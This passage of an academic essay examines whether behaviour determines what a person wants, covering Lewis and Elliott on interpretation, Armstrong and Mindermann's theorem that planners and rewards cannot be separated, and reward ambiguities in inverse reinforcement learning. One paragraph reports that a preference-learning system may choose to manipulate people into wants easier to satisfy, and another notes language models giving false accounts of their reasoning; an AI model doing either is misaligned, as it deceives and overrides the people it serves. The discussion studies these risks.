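Solving one of these problems also tends to introduce another. Ng and Russell's assumption of optimal behaviour narrows down the possible rewards, but nobody behaves optimally. A program that allows for mistakes and false beliefs can be applied to real people, but more interpretations then fit what they do. An engineer can narrow these down again by supplying a prior or a list of possible beliefs, but behaviour alone can't justify either.

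### Elliott's defence of Lewis

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that the trilemma fails as an objection to Lewis because he never relied on a representation theorem. On Elliott's reading, Lewis's theory is about inner states and their typical causes and effects. Common sense gives each kind of mental state a role. A desire for tuna, for example, typically combines with a belief that tuna is on the left to make someone reach left. To interpret Karl, we first find out which physical states play these roles in humans in general, and then which of those states Karl is in.

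A person can have a desire that never shows in his behaviour. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) wrote that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way", because he had asked only about Karl, the man being interpreted. Karl might want fame even if the best interpretation of his own behaviour would not include that desire. He only needs to be in a state that plays the role of a desire for fame in people generally. Similarly, a completely paralysed man can be in pain even though his pain causes none of the usual behaviour.

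This reading also weakens the demand for rationality. Elliott distinguishes ideal rationality from the "near-enough" rationality that common sense expects of people, and cites several letters in which Lewis calls decision theory an idealisation. The correct interpretation of Karl is the one that best fits these modest expectations, which may not be the one that makes him as rational as possible. The 2011 food-truck experiment offers some support. In five of its scenarios, the student took the long way round a building, which no combination of beliefs and desires in the model could justify. Participants still rated his beliefs and desires, and most of the model's largest errors came from those scenarios.

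In discussing underdetermination, Elliott points out that someone can conform to a theory of choice without satisfying all the axioms of a theorem about it. Karla can conform to Jeffrey's theory as long as at least one pair of probabilities and desirabilities fits her preferences. The further axioms in Bolker's theorem are there to prove mathematical results, and common sense gives us no reason to think that people satisfy them. Common sense also doesn't imply that preferences alone determine beliefs, an idea Elliott traces to mid-twentieth-century behaviourists.

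Lewis's theory uses much more than preferences. It also draws on how a person would behave after any course of experience, including experiences he never has. Karl may be afraid of clowns because he is disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes, even if he never meets a clown. His actual choices would then never reveal the fear, but his state still counts as fear because of its place in a larger network of possible causes and effects.

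Elliott also doubts that an interpreter can infer preferences from choices between two options at a time. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when another cyclist comes towards him in the same lane. He would prefer to change lanes. His second choice is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. To test his preference between carrying on and stopping, an experimenter might block the other lane. But when Karl discovers that he can't change lanes, he may conclude that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. His choice would then suggest that he had preferred stopping to carrying on all along. Taking away an option gives people new information, so their choices from a shorter list may not reveal what they preferred when the list was longer. The same could be true of raters who see only two answers, though this extension is a reconstruction.

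Elliott answers the charge of inaccessibility in a similar way. Critics say that an interpreter must know what Karl perceives, and what he takes his options to be, before working out what he believes and wants. Elliott replies that the interpreter can solve for all of these together. The hypothesis that Karl always thinks he has only one option, the one he takes, would fit any behaviour, but a person with reasonable starting beliefs and ordinary experience wouldn't think that way. Bayesian theory of mind similarly infers percepts together with beliefs and desires.

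Elliott argues convincingly that Lewis did not need the theorem, but this does not show that the physical facts determine what Karl wants. Solving for more unknowns requires more constraints, and Elliott acknowledges that Lewis only sketched them. Lewis accepted that facts about causal roles would leave content badly underdetermined, and he added presumptions about which contents are eligible. These presumptions serve as a prior.

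The appeal to typical roles does settle one case that purchases cannot. On Lewis's view, a shopper who wants tuna but mixes up the labels is in a different inner state from one who wants anchovies and reads the labels correctly. The first shopper's state counts as a desire for tuna because, in most people, it leads to getting tuna when they know where the tuna is. Whether he wants tuna therefore depends partly on how the same state works in other people, and no record of his own purchases contains that information.

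## Why behaviour and simplicity cannot separate wants from errors

A shopper's purchases can't show whether he wants anchovies or wants tuna and has mixed up the labels. Even knowing how he would behave in every possible situation wouldn't reveal what he wants and where he goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's complete behaviour is compatible with any wants, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

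### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p, which represents the person's biases, turns a reward function into a policy. To keep the mathematics simple, they consider only policies that specify one action in each state.

Their observer already knows the person's whole policy π and how the environment works. She can predict everything he will do, so watching him any longer would teach her nothing. What she doesn't know is which pair produced the policy. A pair is compatible with π if p(R) = π, and their first theorem shows how little this requires:

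- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p that is able to produce π, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first part holds because a planner that returns π for every reward function also returns π for R, which makes the pair compatible. The second part is true by definition, since a planner that can produce π must produce it from some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that cannot produce it.

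Most other ambiguities in IRL are less serious. Adding the same constant to every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Rawat and Rust report a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to such a constant. But the proof assumes we know how the person plans. If the planner is also unknown, more environments don't help, because π can already describe what the person would do in all of them.

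### What a wrong guess could cost

An AI system that serves someone on the basis of the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of π:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V_R^{*}-V_R^{\pi}$$

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017. Whatever policy the system follows, under some reward function its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

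$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Let M be the gap between the best and worst policies under the reward function where that gap is largest. If the system's policy falls short of the best one by x, its regret is x, and it is better than the worst one by M − x. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, so the system's regret becomes M − x. Since x and M − x add up to M, the regret must be at least M/2 under one of the two reward functions.

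Suppose an assistant can hand the shopper tuna, anchovies or a tin of mixed fish. If he wants tuna, the three options are worth 1, −1 and 0 to him, and if he wants anchovies, they are worth −1, 1 and 0. Handing him tuna or anchovies leads to a regret of 0 or 2, depending on which he wants, while the mixed tin leads to a regret of 1 in both cases. Nothing the assistant can do guarantees a regret below 1.

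*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a similar argument about personal records. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records of someone's life, but she prefers a different action in each. A program that picks the right action in one world with probability q can pick the right action in the other with probability at most 1 − q. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the records are.

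Both results concern the worst case, and an assistant who has good reason to think that most shoppers want tuna will usually do much better. The danger is greater if the system can influence the person. Suppose an advert makes people buy something. They may now want it, or the advert may have interfered with their planner without changing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system may choose to manipulate people even if it thinks that doing so is very unlikely to change their wants. It may do this when the new wants would be very easy to satisfy and satisfying them would do little damage by the standard of the old ones.

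### Four explanations of one tin

Suppose the shopper always takes the anchovies with the picture of tuna on the label. The sensible explanation is that he wants tuna and the picture fools him. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other kinds of explanation, which they call degenerate. The table applies them to this choice.

| Explanation | Reward for taking anchovies | Reward for taking tuna | Planner |
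|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0 | 1 | Goes for the tin he wants, but the picture misleads him |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the anchovies, whatever the rewards are |

All four explanations predict that he takes the anchovies, and they agree about everything else he does. Suppose the shop replaces the label and he starts taking tuna. On the sensible explanation, the picture no longer misleads him. On the greedy explanation, standing in front of correctly labelled tins is a new state, in which the reward is for taking tuna. The greedy reward function gives 1 to whatever he does in each state and 0 to everything else. Because it is built from his whole policy, no experiment on his behaviour could count against it.

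An assistant who accepted the sensible explanation would tell the shopper that the picture is misleading. If she accepted the greedy explanation, she would leave him alone, because whatever he does is what he most wants to do. Under the anti-greedy explanation, she should stop him from doing whatever he is about to do, and under the indifferent one, nothing she does for him matters.

The greedy explanation also has a counterpart for people who choose with some randomness. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability always fits behaviour perfectly. If the shopper takes the anchovies 70 per cent of the time, the rewards are ln 0.7, or −0.36, for anchovies and ln 0.3, or −1.20, for tuna. The difference is 0.85, the same advantage the wrong tin had in the Boltzmann model. These rewards also fit long sequences of actions. In the economists'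 model, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its actions' values. Here that is ln(0.7 + 0.3), or zero, and every other state also has a value of zero, so a person with these rewards would never have a reason to look ahead.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The degenerate explanations look contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived theories by appealing to Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. This length depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible explanation of a person's entire behaviour, while every alternative takes millions of symbols.

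They therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, which have short programs for a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function to get a policy, turning a policy into the greedy reward function, and reversing the signs in a pair. A language is c-reasonable if turning a pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or reversing its signs, never adds more than c bits to its complexity.

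The argument then takes only a few steps. Start with the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R). Add code that applies p to R, which gives the policy π. Then add code that turns π into the greedy reward function R<sub>π</sub> and attaches the greedy planner p<sub>g</sub>. The result is a program for the greedy pair, so

$$K(p_g,R_\pi)\;\le\;K(p,R)+c$$

where K is complexity. The same reasoning works for the anti-greedy and indifferent pairs. If the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 50, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,050. No compatible pair, however sensible, can be more than 50 bits simpler than any of them.

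Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with that function's negative. Applying −p to −R then gives the same policy as applying p to R. Reversing the signs twice restores the original pair, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other:

$$\big|K(-p,-R)-K(p,R)\big|\;\le\;c$$

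A program that searches for the smallest number is about as long as one that searches for the largest. Intuitively, then, a man who wants tuna and is fairly good at getting what he wants is about as simple to describe as a man who hates tuna and is terrible at avoiding what he hates.

How much this matters depends on c. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so one that is only 10 bits more complex than the simplest is 1,024 times less probable. In a published conference review of a draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a reviewer noted that the number of pairs that count as among the simplest grows exponentially with c, and asked for an upper limit on c. The final version leaves readers to judge what is low enough. This is a gap, but it doesn't show that Occam's razor works, because we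 have no reason to think that a difference of a few bits would favour the sensible explanation.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. The greedy planner is slow because it runs the person's policy once for every action it considers, so we might penalise explanations that take long to compute. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a planner could check whether a reward function has the greedy form and, if so, run the policy just once. We might also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but an explanation could meet this requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

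### The part that is a conjecture

These theorems show that the degenerate explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. They can't prove it because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation, and having one would probably solve the original problem.

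The main argument is that a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour contains information that his policy, a complete description of that behaviour, doesn't. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes every price a person would pay. A sensible explanation must also specify how much of each price reflects the irrelevant number and how much reflects his liking for chocolate.

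People also disagree about such matters. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible explanation therefore has to specify many things that the behaviour leaves open, which makes it longer. This argument is weaker if several of the competing explanations would be acceptable, because then only the simplest of them needs to be short.

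A commenter on Armstrong's later post *Learning human preferences* argues that separating out people's wants makes their behaviour easier to describe. When two hockey teams switch ends for the second period, saying that each still wants to score is much shorter than describing every player's movements again. Armstrong replies that separating out wants may be simple only for creatures who already understand one another in terms of wants, and that researchers should investigate the question empirically.

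If the commenter is right, the conjecture may be false, but the theorems still imply that the sensible explanation can't be much simpler than the degenerate ones. The sensible explanation might still be recoverable, though this argument is a reconstruction. The shortest program for the greedy pair has to generate the person's policy. If the shortest way to do that is to compute what he wants and then apply his planner, the program will contain the sensible explanation as an intermediate step. Finding it would require looking at how the program works instead of only at its output.

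### Is this just ordinary underdetermination?

Any body of evidence fits more than one theory. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over this theory, but that doesn't trouble physicists. Armstrong gives two reasons why rival accounts of someone's preferences are more troubling.

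The first difference from physics is practical. An engineer who used the angel theory of gravity would build the same satellites, but an AI system that maximised the wrong preferences would behave very differently from one that maximised the right ones. A commenter gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning. He may want it, or he may wish he could wake up without it. Someone with a bad theory of his mistakes could even conclude that he really wants heroin, since he would seek it out if he ever tried it. The difference is a matter of degree, because someone who cared about the welfare of angels would also act differently under the two theories of gravity, as another commenter points out.

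The second reason is that simplicity counts against the angels but not against the degenerate explanations. This difference is more important, and it makes the result new. The reviewer who asked about the constant thought Everitt and colleagues had essentially proved the regret result already, and urged an emphasis on simplicity instead.

Armstrong and Mindermann write about inferring preferences, not about what makes something a preference, but their simplicity result is also a problem for a theory of content that a naturalist might find tempting. The theory is that a person wants whatever the simplest explanation of his behaviour implies he wants. If the conjecture is right, this theory implies that the shopper wants either nothing or just to do whatever he does.

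Philosophers, unlike engineers, can appeal to what the word "desire" means. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers finds it plausible that a version of the dispositional principle, which links desires to actions through beliefs, is part of what it is to believe and desire. This excludes the anti-greedy explanation, since a state that reliably leads someone to take anchovies is not a desire to avoid them. If the shopper has any states that are linked to his actions in this way, it also excludes the indifferent explanation, on which he has no desires. But it doesn't exclude the greedy explanation, on which he always wants to do exactly what he is doing.

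Armstrong and Mindermann would call this principle a normative assumption, their term for an assumption about rewards or planners that we can't infer from observation. They compare the need for such assumptions to Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" alone.

### Learning how people make mistakes

One way to supply the missing assumption is to start with cases where we already know what someone wants. Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. If we know she wanted to meet the deadline, we can learn that she underestimates how long her work takes, and we can allow for this when her goal is less obvious.

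Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea with simulated people. Each walked a 14-by-14 grid with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The 12 types of walker included some that planned perfectly, some that were short-sighted, some that gave in to temptation, and some that were too confident about where their steps would take them. Half the types also chose with Boltzmann noise.

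The researchers used a neural network as the planner and assumed that a walker plans in the same way on every grid. In one version, the network learned from 7,000 grids with known rewards and then inferred the rewards on another 1,000. In a second version, with no known rewards, the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and the program then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the walker's behaviour. In a third version, the program learned the planner and the rewards from scratch.

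The table compares these versions with two that assumed a fixed planner. The first column of results shows how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 types of walker. The second shows how often each version correctly predicted a perfect planner's next move on grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Reward collected | Moves predicted |
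|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Start near rationality, then adjust | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Assume optimal choice | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row most clearly illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point. The program that learned both the planner and the reward function from scratch predicted behaviour best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Errors in one can offset errors in the other so well that good predictions are no evidence that either is right. Starting with a nearly rational planner was enough to prevent this.

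Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the imprecision of their learned planner, a neural network, outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. When they replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm that assumed optimal choice, the result for perfect planners was 98.1 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. The exact algorithm also did better on the other five types without noise, even though its assumption was false for them. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic for noisy people. On walkers whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise, the exact algorithm scored only 8.7 per cent, and its average over all 12 types was 71.9 per cent, well below both successful learned planners.

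The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, because someone still has to supply the known rewards or the assumption of near-rationality. Economists who assumed that tennis players want to win were surely right, but the serves alone are equally compatible with players who want to lose and are very bad at losing. The assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks is also strong, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, since people may have different rules of thumb for each task.

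More recent work mostly accepts the theorem and looks for assumptions weak enough to be plausible. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses examples with known rewards to learn how wants lead to behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves guarantees for an observer who sees only the behaviour of someone still learning which actions bring reward, but it assumes the learner is trying to maximise a definite reward function.

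An observer who knows a person's goals may still need to know what she experiences to identify her errors. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves this for people who misperceive the results of their choices. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and a gambler fails to notice a quarter of her wins. She will think the machines pay out 45 and 30 per cent of the time. A gambler who notices every win, on machines whose true rates are 45 and 30 per cent, will learn and choose in the same way. An observer who sees only which machines they play can't tell the two gamblers apart, but an observer who also sees the payouts can.

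### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the planner as a black box, so their theorems leave out the processes that produce a person's behaviour. We might naturally hope that those processes would settle what the person wants.

Chalmers distinguishes three kinds of facts an interpreter might start from. Davidson, Quine and Dennett started from behaviour. Lewis allowed all the physical facts about a person, including those about the brain. For an AI system, an interpreter can use computational facts, such as the algorithm it runs and the activity of its artificial neurons. Chalmers reports that philosophers have gradually moved away from purely behavioural approaches. The theorem gives them a further reason to, though this connection is a reconstruction.

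In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show how an agent's inner structure could help identify what it wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. She calls his bet. One algorithm that would lead her to do this estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. Another estimates her chance from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below 0.5. Both produce the same action, but Alice seems to want the money if she is using the first algorithm and to want to lose to Bob if she is using the second.

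This works only if the number in each algorithm represents Alice's chance of winning. If the number in the second algorithm represented Bob's chance instead, she would be calling because he seemed likely to lose, and we should conclude that she wants money. An informational theory of content might determine whose chance the number represents. If the number falls when Bob looks stronger, it carries information about Alice's chance and not his. So theories that are hard to apply directly to desires may still help determine what desires are about, by determining the content of the beliefs that work with them. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that the example depends on what the symbols mean, but this use of informational theories is a reconstruction.

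Armstrong develops the difficulty in *Learning human preferences*. Suppose we have a complete wiring diagram of an agent, with one part that stores its beliefs, another its preferences, and a third that selects actions. If we erase the labels, we could swap "beliefs" and "preferences" when we put them back, and the diagram would still have the right structure. We could also redraw the boundaries so that the part that selects actions contains nearly everything and the other two just pass signals along. That is the indifferent explanation again, and it is simpler than the sensible one because it doesn't need to specify the real boundaries.

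Armstrong proposes adding more assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like, such as that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and that sudden changes in preferences often accompany personal crises. Each assumption rules out some of the wrong labels. A commenter raises the possibility that no part of the agent corresponds to its preferences. They might instead be a summary that onlookers infer from many parts together, in which case there would be nothing to label.

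Researchers who study neural networks face a related problem. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered the activity so that the probe read a black piece as white, the network's moves changed to match. They could train the probe because they knew where the pieces were. To train a similar probe for goals, they would need some examples where they already knew the network's goals. Shah and colleagues needed the same information for their planner, so looking inside a system doesn't by itself remove the need to know some of its wants in advance.

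### Asking people

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists reliable statements of preference among the things that can break a tie between two possible worlds. The shopper's statement "I wanted tuna" favours the sensible explanation only if we assume that he usually knows what he wants and says so. The indifferent explanation counts those words as one more thing he does, because speaking is also behaviour and a complete policy already includes everything he would say.

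In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about inferring everything that people care about, a commenter suggests relying on what people say about how they want their lives to go. The author describes this as a theory of mistakes, in which people can be wrong in anything they do except when they make such statements. The author thinks this is better than most theories of mistakes but warns that it could still be false. For example, people say that they don't want an AI system to influence their values, but some might be better off if they let it argue with them. The commenter agrees, and admits to being almost certainly mistaken about how they want their own life to go.

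People's reports also depend on how someone asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of survey questions can change what people say about their values. Similarly, Chalmers notes that when language models write out their reasoning, they often give false accounts of why they reached an answer.

Still, people judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Armstrong has since proposed extracting these assumptions from people and giving them to AI systems. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes one version of the plan, which starts from simple preferences within people's own models of a situation, such as preferring one outcome to another, and combines them step by step into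 a single utility function.

One objection is that people's rules for interpreting one another are as hard to identify as their preferences. An observer studying how a woman interprets the shopper has only her behaviour and her brain to go on, and the woman makes mistakes too. If she thinks he wants anchovies but would change her mind after looking at the label, a program that copied her judgment would copy her error.

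Armstrong accepts that the two tasks are about equally hard. In the discussion of *Learning human preferences*, he suggests that if any one of preferences, biases and people's understanding of one another were easy to work out, the others would be too. In his optimistic scenario, a program given a few assumptions could learn the rest, while in his pessimistic one, the three are so entangled that even many examples would not separate them.

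## Priors: choosing among preferences that fit equally well

Suppose an engineer got past these difficulties and knew exactly how a shopper's wants produce his choices, including his mistakes. Even if she could watch him for as long as she liked, several reward functions would fit everything he did, and she would need a prior to choose between them. Some of these functions differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, while others differ in which fish they imply he wants.

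### What a correct behavioural model leaves open

The mildest ambiguity is rescaling, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Rescaling never changes which of two policies is better, and in the Boltzmann model the ambiguity disappears if the engineer knows β.

A second ambiguity is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. To the reward for each step she adds the discounted potential of the next state s′, minus the potential of the present one:

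$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

A person then gets a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Suppose the shopper gets 10 from eating a tin of tuna and nothing from anything else, and γ is 0.9. If having a tin at home has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the rewards change like this:

| What he does | Original reward | Shaped reward |
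|---|---|---|
| Buys a tin | 0 | 9 |
| Eats it | 10 | 0 |
| Keeps it for another step | 0 | −1 |
| Throws it away | 0 | −10 |

Under both functions, buying a tin and then eating it is worth 9 in advance, and buying one and throwing it away is worth nothing. The functions also agree on every other plan that starts without a tin. His behaviour therefore can't show whether he likes eating tuna, or likes acquiring tins and hates to part with one uneaten.

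The third ambiguity comes from shifting reward between the states that an action might lead to. Suppose a café sells a cheese sandwich, worth 0 to the shopper, and a fish sandwich that contains tuna half the time and anchovies the other half. His choices depend only on the average value of the fish sandwich, so two opposite reward functions fit them equally well:

| | Tuna | Anchovies | Fish sandwich with either filling | Fish sandwich once it always contains tuna |
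|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second function | −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

With β at 2, both functions predict that he orders the fish sandwich 88 per cent of the time. If the café stops using anchovies and tells him so, the first function predicts that he will order the fish sandwich more than 99 per cent of the time, and the second predicts 12 per cent. An assistant who had learned the second function when the first was true would then wrongly bring him cheese.

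### Where the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate prove that if a person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, or follows the causal-entropy model, shaping and shifts between successor states are the only ambiguities left in his reward function. Neither affects how the reward function ranks policies in the environment where the program learned it. A program that stays in that environment can therefore use any reward function that fits, if the behavioural model is correct. The guarantee is weaker if the person always chooses optimally, because his choices then rarely show how he ranks the options he passes over.

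The guarantee disappears once the environment changes. Skalse and Abate show that if the new environment's transition probabilities differ at all from the old ones, any set of reward functions that fit the same behaviour includes some that are about as far apart as their distance measure allows. The café example shows how even a small change can matter. Suppose tuna is worth 1,001 and anchovies −999, or the other way round. Both functions still value the fish sandwich at 1. If the share of tuna rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the sandwich's value becomes 21 under the first function and −19 under the second. A similar result holds for changes in the discount factor, because the bonuses and repayments in potential shaping cancel only at the original discount factor.

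The theorem applies whatever the person's true wants are, however ordinary. But it doesn't imply that a program will pick one of the bad functions. A program with a sensible prior would assign a very low probability to a value of 1,001 for tuna.

The engineer could also gather more evidence from a second, sufficiently different environment. For example, if the café used tuna 90 per cent of the time, the fish sandwich would be worth 2.6 under the first function and −0.6 under the second. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments to choose. Their program first tries every available environment once, then repeatedly picks the one that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, it learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations other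 methods needed.

This is useful for a robotics laboratory, which can easily change an object's weight or friction before asking an expert to move it again, but it's harder to change a person's circumstances. The guarantee for environments outside the available set also includes an error that more demonstrations may never remove. Villin and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of features the engineer already knows, so their method relies on a prior too.

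### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson's comparison between rival interpretations and temperature scales is right for some of these ambiguities, though it seemed wrong for Karla. It fits rescaling exactly. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) follows the usual practice of treating two sets of values as the same if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit the same way, multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32.

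Potential shaping fits the comparison if wants concern whole courses of events. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all gambles between courses of events with the same starting point the same way if and only if they differ by shaping and rescaling. In the tin example, shaping subtracts 10 from the total for every course that starts with a tin in hand, which only moves the zero point. But the comparison fails if wants concern particular outcomes. Wanting to eat tuna and wanting to acquire tins have different conditions of satisfaction, and on Schroeder's theory they would be different brain states, because the learning signal would respond to different things.

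The two functions in the café rank tuna and anchovies differently, so shifts between successor states don't fit the comparison at all. The functions are more like two thermometers that give the same average for the day but differ on whether the morning was warmer than the afternoon.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in the economists' model. To narrow the possibilities further, an investigator must restrict the form of the rewards or adopt a normalisation, which fixes the potential by convention. Normalisation is a common way to get a single answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), for example, uses it to select one function from each set of functions related by shaping.

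Setting one reward to zero is a harmless convention as long as nobody treats the result as a finding about what someone wants. In the tuna example, if an economist sets the reward for throwing a tin away to zero, the rewards imply that the shopper likes eating tuna, but if she sets the reward for eating it to zero, they imply that he likes buying it. Both conventions fit his behaviour equally well, so she can't use either to argue that he wants one thing and not the other. She would need a prior for that, which is a claim about what people are likely to want.

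### Lewis's underdetermination argument

Lewis argued in 1983 that a person's evidence and choices leave his beliefs and desires radically underdetermined. Elliott reconstructs the argument for an imaginary man, Typikarl, whose psychology is perfectly typical. Typikarl maximises expected utility, revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and never changes his basic values, so an interpreter doesn't have to allow for mistakes.

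Consider three possible worlds in which Typikarl sees and does exactly the same things throughout his life. We might imagine that they differ only in how many fish live in a lake he never visits. Elliott supplies the following numbers, though not the lake:

| Fish in the lake | Probability, first interpretation | Value, first interpretation | Probability, second interpretation | Value, second interpretation |
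|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Some | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Many | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On both interpretations, the three worlds have a total probability of 0.6 and an average value of 7:

$$\frac{0.1\times3+0.2\times6+0.3\times9}{0.6}=\frac{0.3\times7+0.3\times7}{0.6}=7$$

Anything Typikarl could do or observe is compatible with all three worlds or with none, so the two interpretations predict the same choices whatever evidence he gets. But on the first interpretation he hopes the lake is full of fish and thinks it fairly likely, while on the second he is sure it isn't full and prefers it that way.

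An interpreter can make the same kind of substitution for anything that Typikarl's evidence and options don't distinguish. This covers a great deal, since people care about much more than their own movements and experiences. The argument resembles the café example, though the comparison is a reconstruction, because in both an average stays the same while the values behind it change. Lewis's version also changes the beliefs, which gives the interpreter more freedom.

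Lewis's remedy was to rule out some combinations of belief and desire from the start. The rest are eligible, meaning that they are serious candidates for what a person thinks and wants. Whenever an ineligible combination fits the facts, a more eligible one fits them equally well and is correct.

### Natural contents and reasonable desires

Philosophers have understood eligibility in two ways. On one reading, a content is more eligible if it concerns more natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. Being green is more natural than being grue, a property Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Theodore Sider and others have used this idea of eligibility to explain what words mean.

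On the other reading, an interpretation is more eligible if the attitudes it assigns are more reasonable for someone with the person's history. Elliott attributes this reading to Lewis, who saw it as a form of the Principle of Charity. Lewis's examples connect the two readings. He thought we should take people to believe that things are green, not grue, and to want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday and, in that case, a life that lasts an even number of weeks. The Monday desire is unreasonable partly because it groups outcomes so unnaturally.

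Both readings have critics. Wolfgang Schwarz argued in 2014 that there is no evidence Lewis ever thought naturalness helps determine what words mean, and that Lewis's account of language gives good reasons against the idea. Robert Williams argued in 2007 that the proposal is well motivated but has severe limitations. People often want things that are far from natural in this sense, such as a good birthday party or a promotion, which is an obvious difficulty for a theory of desire. If naturalness counted for too much, the theory might misinterpret a desire for tuna as a desire for some amount of protein.

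Elliott points out that Lewis said little about what reasonableness requires and gave hardly any argument that it would narrow the interpretations down enough. Reasonableness also seems to be a normative notion, which is awkward for a theory that is supposed to use only non-normative facts. If it only breaks ties, people can still have strange desires, which weakens the objection that it would rule them out. A man who spends his weekends switching on strangers' radios gives an interpreter evidence that his desires are strange. The principle excludes only strange desires that make no difference to what anyone like him would do, whatever evidence they had.

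### The same choice in machine learning

Engineers also need to exclude some reward functions, or at least make them less probable. The table pairs four of their methods for doing this with Lewis's ideas. The pairing is a reconstruction.

| Prior | Rewards it favours | Nearest idea about eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen features | Combinations of features on the engineer's list | Only listed contents are eligible |
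| Simplicity | Functions with few non-zero rewards, or with a short description | Naturalness |
| Inductive bias of a neural network | Functions the network learns easily | Naturalness, as measured by the network |
| Pretraining on human text | Wants that fit what people write | Reasonableness |

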